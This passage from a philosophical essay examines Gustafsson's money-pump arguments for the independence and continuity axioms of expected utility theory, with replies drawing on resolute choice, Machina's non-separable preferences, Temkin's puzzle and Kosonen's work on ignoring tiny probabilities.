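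Defenders of Allais preferences can hardly reject this dominance principle. Buchak accepts a stronger one, and her risk-weighted expected utility theory satisfies dominance while permitting Allais preferences. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the utility of each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. L1 then has value 1, and L2 has value 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. L3 has value 0.11² = 0.0121, and L4 has value 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. The agent therefore has the Allais preferences, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3, but making an outcome worse never raises the value of a lottery.

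The dispute is therefore about how the agent chooses over time. Gustafsson assumes backward induction and decision-tree separability. Under separability, once the coin lands heads, the agent must ignore what would have happened after tails and treat the choice between L3 and L4 as if it were the only one they had ever faced.

### Sticking to a plan

Buchak, McClennen and Machina all wrote before Gustafsson's 2021 paper and were responding to earlier arguments about sequential choice. Hill (2020) is another such critic, concerned with ambiguity, as in Ellsberg's urn. Hill argues that the standard treatments misstate dynamic consistency, roughly the requirement that agents carry out their plans, and that a better statement of it removes the conflict with rivals to expected utility theory. But dynamic consistency is not a premise of Gustafsson's pump, so a defender of Ellsberg preferences would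 still have to say which of the pump's premises is false.

One can accept that the agent pays but deny that this shows they are irrational, because they cannot make their future self refuse the swap. Gustafsson discusses this objection for cyclic preferences and cites Buchak among its sources. He replies that the agent's own preferences are at fault, and this reply would apply equally to Allais preferences.

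An agent who follows McClennen's resolute choice avoids paying anything by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. This would also block the Independence Money Pump. The drawback is that if the coin lands tails, the agent must turn down a sure million, less the $200 fee, even though they would then prefer it to L2.

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, reads McClennen as holding that the agent should carry out the plan because it is a reasonable compromise between their earlier and later selves, from which all of them gain. On this reading, merely having adopted the plan does not bind the agent. This seems right about the pump. An agent who could not trust themselves to follow the plan would have paid $100 before the toss and would now hold L2 minus $100, while the resolute agent holds L2.

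Gustafsson considers and rejects a similar rationale from the philosopher David Gauthier. The comparison with L2 minus $100 was a good reason to adopt the plan. After tails, however, the agent is choosing between L2 and a sure million minus $200, and they prefer the million. L2 minus $100 is no longer one of the options. Gustafsson says that if the agent's preferences reflect everything they care about, it is irrational to act against them. Bermúdez (2010) has a related worry that resolute choice looks compelling from a different perspective than the one from which it could guide action.

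A resolute agent might instead change their preferences to fit the plan, so that after tails they no longer want the million. Gustafsson answers that this concedes the argument, because having to change one's preferences to avoid exploitation is a reason to think the original preferences were irrational. He adds that adopting a plan in a way that changes one's preferences is a further option, missing from the original decision tree. If we add it, we can also attach a penalty that makes it unattractive, and the agent is again open to exploitation.

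He says the same about agents who make themselves unable to deviate from the plan. Sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast and sailing past them untied were different options for Odysseus. An agent who has only made a plan can still break it.

Rabinowicz takes a position between McClennen and Gustafsson. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), he agrees that a resolute chooser cannot be exploited, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to individual actions rather than whole sequences. He also questions whether being exploitable must be a sign of irrationality. This gives Gustafsson some support against McClennen, but weakens the inference from the agent's payment to a fault in the agent's preferences. If every choice was rational when the agent made it, one may doubt that anything else must be irrational.

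In the 2014 paper, Rabinowicz concludes that money-pump arguments give conditional advice. An exploiter can succeed only against someone who makes each decision separately, so anyone who will decide that way should have preferences that don't expose them to exploitation. His examples concern cyclic preferences and the laws of probability, but the reasoning extends to Allais preferences. A person who could settle all their future choices at once could keep such preferences without being exploited. Rabinowicz notes that few people can do this, since self-control may not reach far enough into the future. The advice would therefore apply to most of us, but Gustafsson draws the stronger conclusion that the preferences are irrational for everyone.

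Rabinowicz had earlier tried to combine foresight with resoluteness. *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) describes a "wise" chooser, who predicts their own later choices but may also adjust their preferences to a plan. This requires giving up the separability of preferences. Gustafsson's objection to agents who revise their preferences applies here too, unless the agent had reason to hold the adjusted preferences all along.

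### Risks already borne

Machina offers such a reason in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). On his account, the agent's later preferences are their original preferences, applied to what remains of a gamble whose other risks they have already borne. After heads, the agent still takes into account that the coin could have landed tails, so they have no temptation to resist.

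Machina's best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, whom Gustafsson calls Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent as to which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This violates independence, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either of them. Suppose the coin comes up for Abigail. If only the remaining options mattered, the mother should want to toss again, because she has the same options as before. Instead she gives the treat to Abigail, which seems reasonable.

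Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational, but says she cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Once the outcomes include this difference, the mother's choice after the toss depends only on what can still happen, so she does not violate separability.

The agent in the pump could give the same kind of reply, saying that they care about sticking to their plan or about not being exploited. Gustafsson denies that it is rational to care about either for its own sake. He argues that having made a plan gives the agent no reason to follow it now, whatever reasons they had for making it, and that a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost.

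A dislike of being exploited would not help the agent much anyway. Suppose it makes them refuse to pay $100 before the toss. After the toss, they can no longer pay for the gamble they could have kept, so the dislike gives them no reason to refuse the swap, and they accept it. They end up with the original odds minus $200.

Gustafsson allows the mother to care about fairness but forbids other agents to care about the past. He acknowledges that his restriction is "a departure from a purely formal approach to decision theory". Following the philosopher John Broome, he argues that some restriction is unavoidable, because if people could rationally distinguish outcomes however they liked, no pattern of choices would count as irrational. That is a good reason to accept some rule, but not specifically one that lets in fairness and keeps out the risks one has already borne.

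Gustafsson's case against plans is strongest for cyclic preferences, such as those of the job candidate with three contracts. Suppose the candidate plans to keep A and is later tempted by C. They already preferred C to A when they made the plan, so apart from the plan itself, they have no reason to keep A.

An agent with Allais preferences who ranks all the plans in the pump from the start, ignoring the initial offer, will not rank accepting both swaps highest, because refusing both gives the same odds without the fees. Their best plan is therefore to refuse at least one swap that they will later want. In the example with r(p) = p², and with fees too small to matter, the best plan is to refuse the swap after heads and accept the sure million after tails. This gives a 55.5% chance of $1 million, with a value of 0.555² = 0.308, compared with 0.55² + 0.05² = 0.305 for the starting gamble. If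 the coin lands heads, the agent will want L4 rather than L3. But they did not want to make that swap when they considered the gamble as a whole, and they can give a reason for refusing it that does not mention having made a plan.

Gustafsson's reply begs the question against this agent. He assumes separability, the principle Machina rejects, when he says that the million they would have won after tails no longer gives them any reason.

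Machina's view still has a difficulty. After heads, the agent faces the same choice in which L4 seemed better, and anything that can still happen to them could also happen to someone who was offered L3 and L4 directly. Machina has to say that the two may rationally choose differently because a coin could have landed the other way. In the mother's case, we can explain that the toss matters because it made the outcome fair to both children. It is much harder to explain why it should matter to someone who is gambling only for themselves. This difficulty is a good reason to keep separability, even though the money pump will not persuade someone who is prepared to reject it.

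### A reply to Gustafsson by name

The discussion of Kendiukhov's post includes a direct answer to Gustafsson. Starting from Hammond's result, Kendiukhov points out that independence follows only if agents both carry out their plans and ignore branches that are no longer possible. Agents who carry out their plans but still take those branches into account can violate independence without being exploited. Kendiukhov originally wrote that agents who use backward induction are safe too. Thornley corrected this in the comments, pointing out that such agents can end up paying for what they could have kept, which is a money pump by Gustafsson's definition. Kendiukhov agreed, and now regards resolute choice as the better defence.

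Thornley also cites the book's chapter on resolute choice, summarizing it as saying that a resolute agent either acts against their preferences or changes them. Kendiukhov answers with the example of an investor who wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible over their lifetime, an approach known as ergodicity economics. This goal never changes, so the investor neither acts against their preferences nor revises them. Kendiukhov argues that they only seem to do so if we insist that their real preferences concern each choice on its own.

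This is a fair answer to the dilemma, and in substance it is Machina's position. But the dilemma omits Gustafsson's remaining reply, that it is irrational to care about closed possibilities for their own sake. That reply applies directly to an investor who cares about the whole course of their wealth, including the parts that chance has ruled out, and Kendiukhov does not say why caring about those parts is rational.

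The investor in the example may not violate independence. One commenter argues that the investor behaves like someone who maximises the expected logarithm of their final wealth, which is an ordinary case of expected utility theory. Kendiukhov replies that when gains add up instead of compounding, the investor is neutral about risk, but someone who maximises expected log wealth is not.

Another commenter argues that people who obey independence also carry out their plans, so an investor who does so has not yet shown that resoluteness is rational. To show that, Kendiukhov would need a case in which the investor would want to abandon the plan if they considered only what is still possible, but is right to keep to it. The Allais agent after heads would want to abandon the plan on that basis, but Machina and Gustafsson disagree about whether the agent is right to refuse L4.

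## The weaker argument for continuity

Suppose you prefer two candy bars (A) to one bar (B), and one bar to sudden death (C), but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. Then no lottery between A and C is better than B, so you violate continuity. Gustafsson takes this example from a 1953 paper by the economist Armen Alchian.

An agent who prefers A to B and B to C can violate continuity in four ways:

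- Any risk of C is too much: the agent prefers B to every lottery between A and C.
- Any chance of A is enough: the agent prefers every lottery between A and C to B.
- The agent is indifferent between B and some lottery, but no lottery is better than B, or none is worse.
- The agent has a preferential gap between B and some lottery, and again no lottery is better than B, or none is worse.

Completeness rules out the gaps, while transitivity and independence rule out the violations that involve indifference. Suppose you are indifferent between one candy bar and a lottery with a 90% chance of two bars and a 10% chance of death. Independence implies that you prefer a similar lottery with a 95% chance of two bars to this one, and this one to a lottery with an 85% chance. Transitivity then implies that you prefer the 95% lottery to one bar and one bar to the 85% lottery, as continuity requires.

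Completeness and independence have no other role in the argument. Someone who rejects either of them still has to deal with Gustafsson's two pumps, which apply to agents who find any risk of C too great or any chance of A good enough.

### A fixed fee for a tiny change

Suppose you have two candy bars and a one-in-a-billion risk of sudden death. You prefer two bars minus ten cents to one bar, and you prefer one bar to any lottery between two bars and death. If an exploiter offers to remove the risk for ten cents, then by transitivity you pay. You would pay the same ten cents if the risk were one in a trillion.

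An agent who obeys expected utility theory would also pay something, but the amount would shrink with the risk. If they would pay at most one cent to remove a risk of one in a billion, they would pay at most about a thousandth of a cent to remove a risk of one in a trillion. Your fee doesn't shrink, however small the risk gets. Gustafsson calls this the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, after lexicographic orderings, in which one consideration decides the ranking and the others only break ties.

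The Lexi-Optimist Pump is its mirror image. Suppose someone prefers any chance of eternal bliss, however small, to $100 for sure. They have $50, and an exploiter offers them a one-in-a-billion chance of bliss for all of it. They prefer that chance with no money to $100 for sure, and they prefer $100 to $50, so they pay, and they would pay as much for a one-in-a-trillion chance.

Each pump consists of a single choice, so it needs neither backward induction nor decision-tree separability. Resolute choice doesn't help an agent avoid the pump, because there is no later temptation to resist. Resolute choice is only indirectly relevant to the argument for continuity, because that argument also relies on completeness, transitivity and independence, all of which Gustafsson defends with pumps that involve later choices.

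Neither agent suffers a sure loss, because you are slightly safer after paying the ten cents and the other person has a chance of bliss. The Principle of Unexploitability therefore does not apply, since it forbids only paying for what one could have had by walking away.

### Why no ordinary pump would work

A cleverer exploiter could not turn this into a sure loss. To show this, Gustafsson describes a theory called Stochastic Leximin. To compare two prospects, find the worst outcome that is more likely under one than under the other, and prefer the prospect that makes it less likely. If every outcome is equally likely under both, be indifferent. (The book's footnote has the comparison the wrong way round, so that the theory as printed would prefer death to a candy bar.)

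Stochastic Leximin satisfies completeness and transitivity if the agent's ranking of outcomes does. It also satisfies independence. Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third shrinks the differences between their probabilities without reversing any, so the same outcome still determines the comparison. But the theory violates continuity, because any risk of death makes a lottery worse than one candy bar.

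Gustafsson cites Kowalczyk (2020) for the claim that nobody can pump an agent with these preferences to a sure loss. A result in Hammond (1992) helps explain why. Any preference ordering that satisfies the strong form of independence can guide behaviour consistently through every finite decision tree, so the agent's later choices agree with the plan they liked best at the start. That plan never includes paying for something they could have kept, because walking away would be better.

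Gustafsson therefore needs a new premise, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. It applies when an agent knows the decision problem, would get some prospect X by walking away from all offers, and prefers X to a souring of X that is worse by some fixed amount. Under this principle, a rational agent does not follow a plan that is arbitrarily likely to give them the souring. Gustafsson admits that this may be less plausible than the original principle, but he finds it compelling. An agent who violates it pays a fixed sum to an exploiter whose chance of having to give anything in return is as small as we like.

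Gustafsson points out that the two pumps are similar in structure to Hammond's 1998 argument for continuity. That argument assumes that behaviour is continuous. Hammond had already used such an assumption in 1992, calling it "minor but necessary". It concerns a sequence of decision trees that differ only in their probabilities, which approach those of a final tree. Under the assumption, a move that is acceptable in every tree from some point in the sequence onward is also acceptable in the final tree.

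Someone who cares first about the risk of death and only then about candy violates this condition. Given a choice between two candy bars with a 10% risk of death and one bar with a slightly lower risk, they choose the one bar, however small the difference in risk. If the risks are equal, they choose two bars. Hammond simply rules out such jumps, whereas Gustafsson argues against them on the grounds that an exploiter can charge for a tiny change in probability.

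### Is the new premise acceptable?

In any one pump, the risk has a definite size, and an agent who obeys expected utility theory might also pay to remove it. Paying ten cents to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death is reasonable for someone who values their life at more than $100 million. So a single payment does not show that the agent is irrational. The fault, if there is one, is that the agent would pay the same fee to remove ever smaller risks. This fits awkwardly with the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, by which we infer that preferences are irrational from what an agent would do in one possible situation.

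We can avoid this problem by reading Limit Unexploitability as a requirement on the whole series of choices, so that for any fixed fee, some risk must be too small to be worth paying the fee to avoid. But this is nearly the same as continuity applied to two bars, two bars minus ten cents, and death. Someone who thinks that no candy bar is worth any risk of death will probably say the same about ten cents. The argument for independence also assumed a small part of its conclusion, but that part was a dominance principle that critics such as Buchak accept, whereas critics of continuity deny the part assumed here.

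Gustafsson considers the objection that an agent might prefer A to C by an infinite amount, so that paying for a tiny chance of A would not be clearly irrational. He replies that such an agent should be willing to pay any finite sum for the tiniest increase in the chance of A, which "seems fanatic". But he concedes in a footnote that infinite differences in preference may be what would justify this behaviour. He concludes that the argument seems compelling if the agent has no rationally permissible infinite differences in preference.

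That is a large concession. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) observe in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that giving one consideration absolute priority over another works much like an infinite difference in value. A person who refuses any risk of death for a candy bar can describe their preferences in this way. To show that this person is irrational, Gustafsson would need a separate argument that rational preferences contain no infinite differences, but he offers only the charge of fanaticism.

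### Reaching disaster in small steps

One such argument comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Larry Temkin, who defends rejecting continuity in extreme cases. In 2001, he imagined a series of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls one dollar at a time to zero. A small enough risk of losing a dollar seems worth taking for a large enough chance of gaining one. But a rich person may think that no chance of an extra dollar is worth any risk of losing everything.

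Temkin argued that these judgments conflict if we accept transitivity and a principle of substitution, on which exchanging a prize in a lottery for an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good. The substitution principle follows from the biconditional version of independence. Temkin has long criticised transitivity, and his paper gives the impression that it is the principle we should give up.

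Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that his proof is circular, because it assumes that lotteries have expected utilities measured by real numbers, which already implies continuity. They then give a better proof. Take five outcomes, a to e, each slightly worse than the one before. Suppose that b is as good as some lottery between a and c, c as good as some lottery between b and d, and d as good as some lottery between c and e. If we replace d and then c with these lotteries, b is as good as a compound lottery with a as its best prize and some risk of e. If the better prize has a 90% chance in each of the three lotteries, the risk of e is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

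The same steps work for a series of any length. Someone who accepts transitivity and substitution but refuses to risk everything for a dollar must therefore refuse some gamble with only a dollar or two at stake.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept this consequence. They think that incomes stop being satisfactory at some point in the series, and that one may reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory income for a chance of an extra dollar. If we cannot say exactly where this border lies, that would explain why every small gamble looks acceptable, just as removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. *Unacceptable risks and the continuity axiom* (2012) instead rejects Temkin's puzzle, arguing that the puzzle relies on two inconsistent ideas of how value adds up, and that on each idea, one of the conflicting principles is implausible.

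The Lexi-Pessimist Pump counts against the view that one may refuse every gamble at the border between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. Suppose the lowest satisfactory income is $50,000, and you will not risk falling below it for any chance of an extra dollar. If you have $50,001 with a one-in-a-billion risk of getting $49,999 instead, you would pay 50 cents to avoid that risk of losing two dollars. It is hard to believe that those two dollars make an infinite difference, so Limit Unexploitability is much more convincing here than in the case of death.

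The reasoning may extend to the candy bars. We can get from a long life to sudden death through a series of lives, each a minute shorter than the last. If the other axioms hold, someone who refuses any risk of death for a candy bar must also, at some step in the series, refuse every gamble even though only a minute or two of life is at stake. They can still say that one minute matters infinitely more than the others, but this is harder to defend than saying that death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar.

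### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Limit Unexploitability. The closest discussion is in Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), which uses Gustafsson's pumps against the view that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. Some philosophers hold this view because otherwise a stranger could get our money by promising a sufficiently vast reward, since even a tiny chance that the promise is true would give paying a higher expected utility than refusing.

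Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a thousand. They value a one-in-a-thousand chance of some huge prize at $1,000, and any smaller chance at nothing. They hold a ticket whose chance of winning the prize is just under one in a thousand. An exploiter can charge them, say, $500 to raise that chance to exactly one in a thousand, however small the increase. Kosonen points out that people who try to ignore small probabilities therefore end up caring a great deal about very small changes in probability.

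Kosonen considers several ways to weaken this result. The agent could ignore a chance of exactly one in a thousand as well, and count only higher ones. This avoids violating continuity but breaks a related axiom, and an exploiter can still charge the agent for a tiny increase in probability from just below the threshold to just above it. The agent could instead give reduced weight to probabilities just above the threshold. The agent would then pay less, but a larger prize could make up for the reduction. One might also say the threshold is vague.

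Kosonen finds the continuity pump less worrying than the one for independence, because the agent gets a slightly better chance in return for their money. Agents who maximise expected utility with no upper limit on utility also accept gambles arbitrarily close to a certain loss if the possible reward is large enough. But unlike agents who ignore small probabilities, they do not pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability.

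Ignoring small probabilities also violates independence. Suppose the same agent prefers a coin flip for a great prize to a good prize for sure. Now suppose they get the option they choose only if an event with probability 0.0015 occurs. The chance of the great prize falls to 0.00075, which they ignore, while the chance of the good prize is 0.0015, which they count. Their preference reverses, so the Independence Money Pump works against them.

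Kosonen examines five ways of escaping that pump and rejects them all:

- Judging each offer in isolation avoids this pump but not a reversed one. There the agent pays to exchange the small chance of the great prize for the chance of the good one, then switches back if the event happens.
- Another policy is to avoid moves that may lead to a plan one would not choose from among all the plans. It gives no guidance here, because both paying and refusing lead to such a plan.
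- Refusing to pay for what one could keep for free stops this pump. In a variant with three options, though, the agent pays two fees for a gamble that they could have had for one.
- Refusing to pay more than necessary solves that variant but seems arbitrary, since the agent may still end up with a gamble they like even less. It also fails if the exploiter slightly changes the odds.
- Resolute choice can require the agent to keep a terrible gamble.

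To show the problem with resolute choice, Kosonen describes an agent who will almost certainly get a barely positive outcome. But if an event with probability 0.002 happens, they face a 49% chance of something very bad. At the start, the chance of the bad outcome is 0.00098, so they ignore it and plan to refuse any later trade. If the event happens, they must stick to their plan and keep the 49% risk, even though they could trade it for getting nothing. The bad outcome can be arbitrarily bad and the possible gain arbitrarily small.

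Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities cannot plausibly rely on resolute choice, even if people with Allais preferences can. An agent who rejects resolute choice does no better, because they would commit in advance to keeping the gamble if they could.
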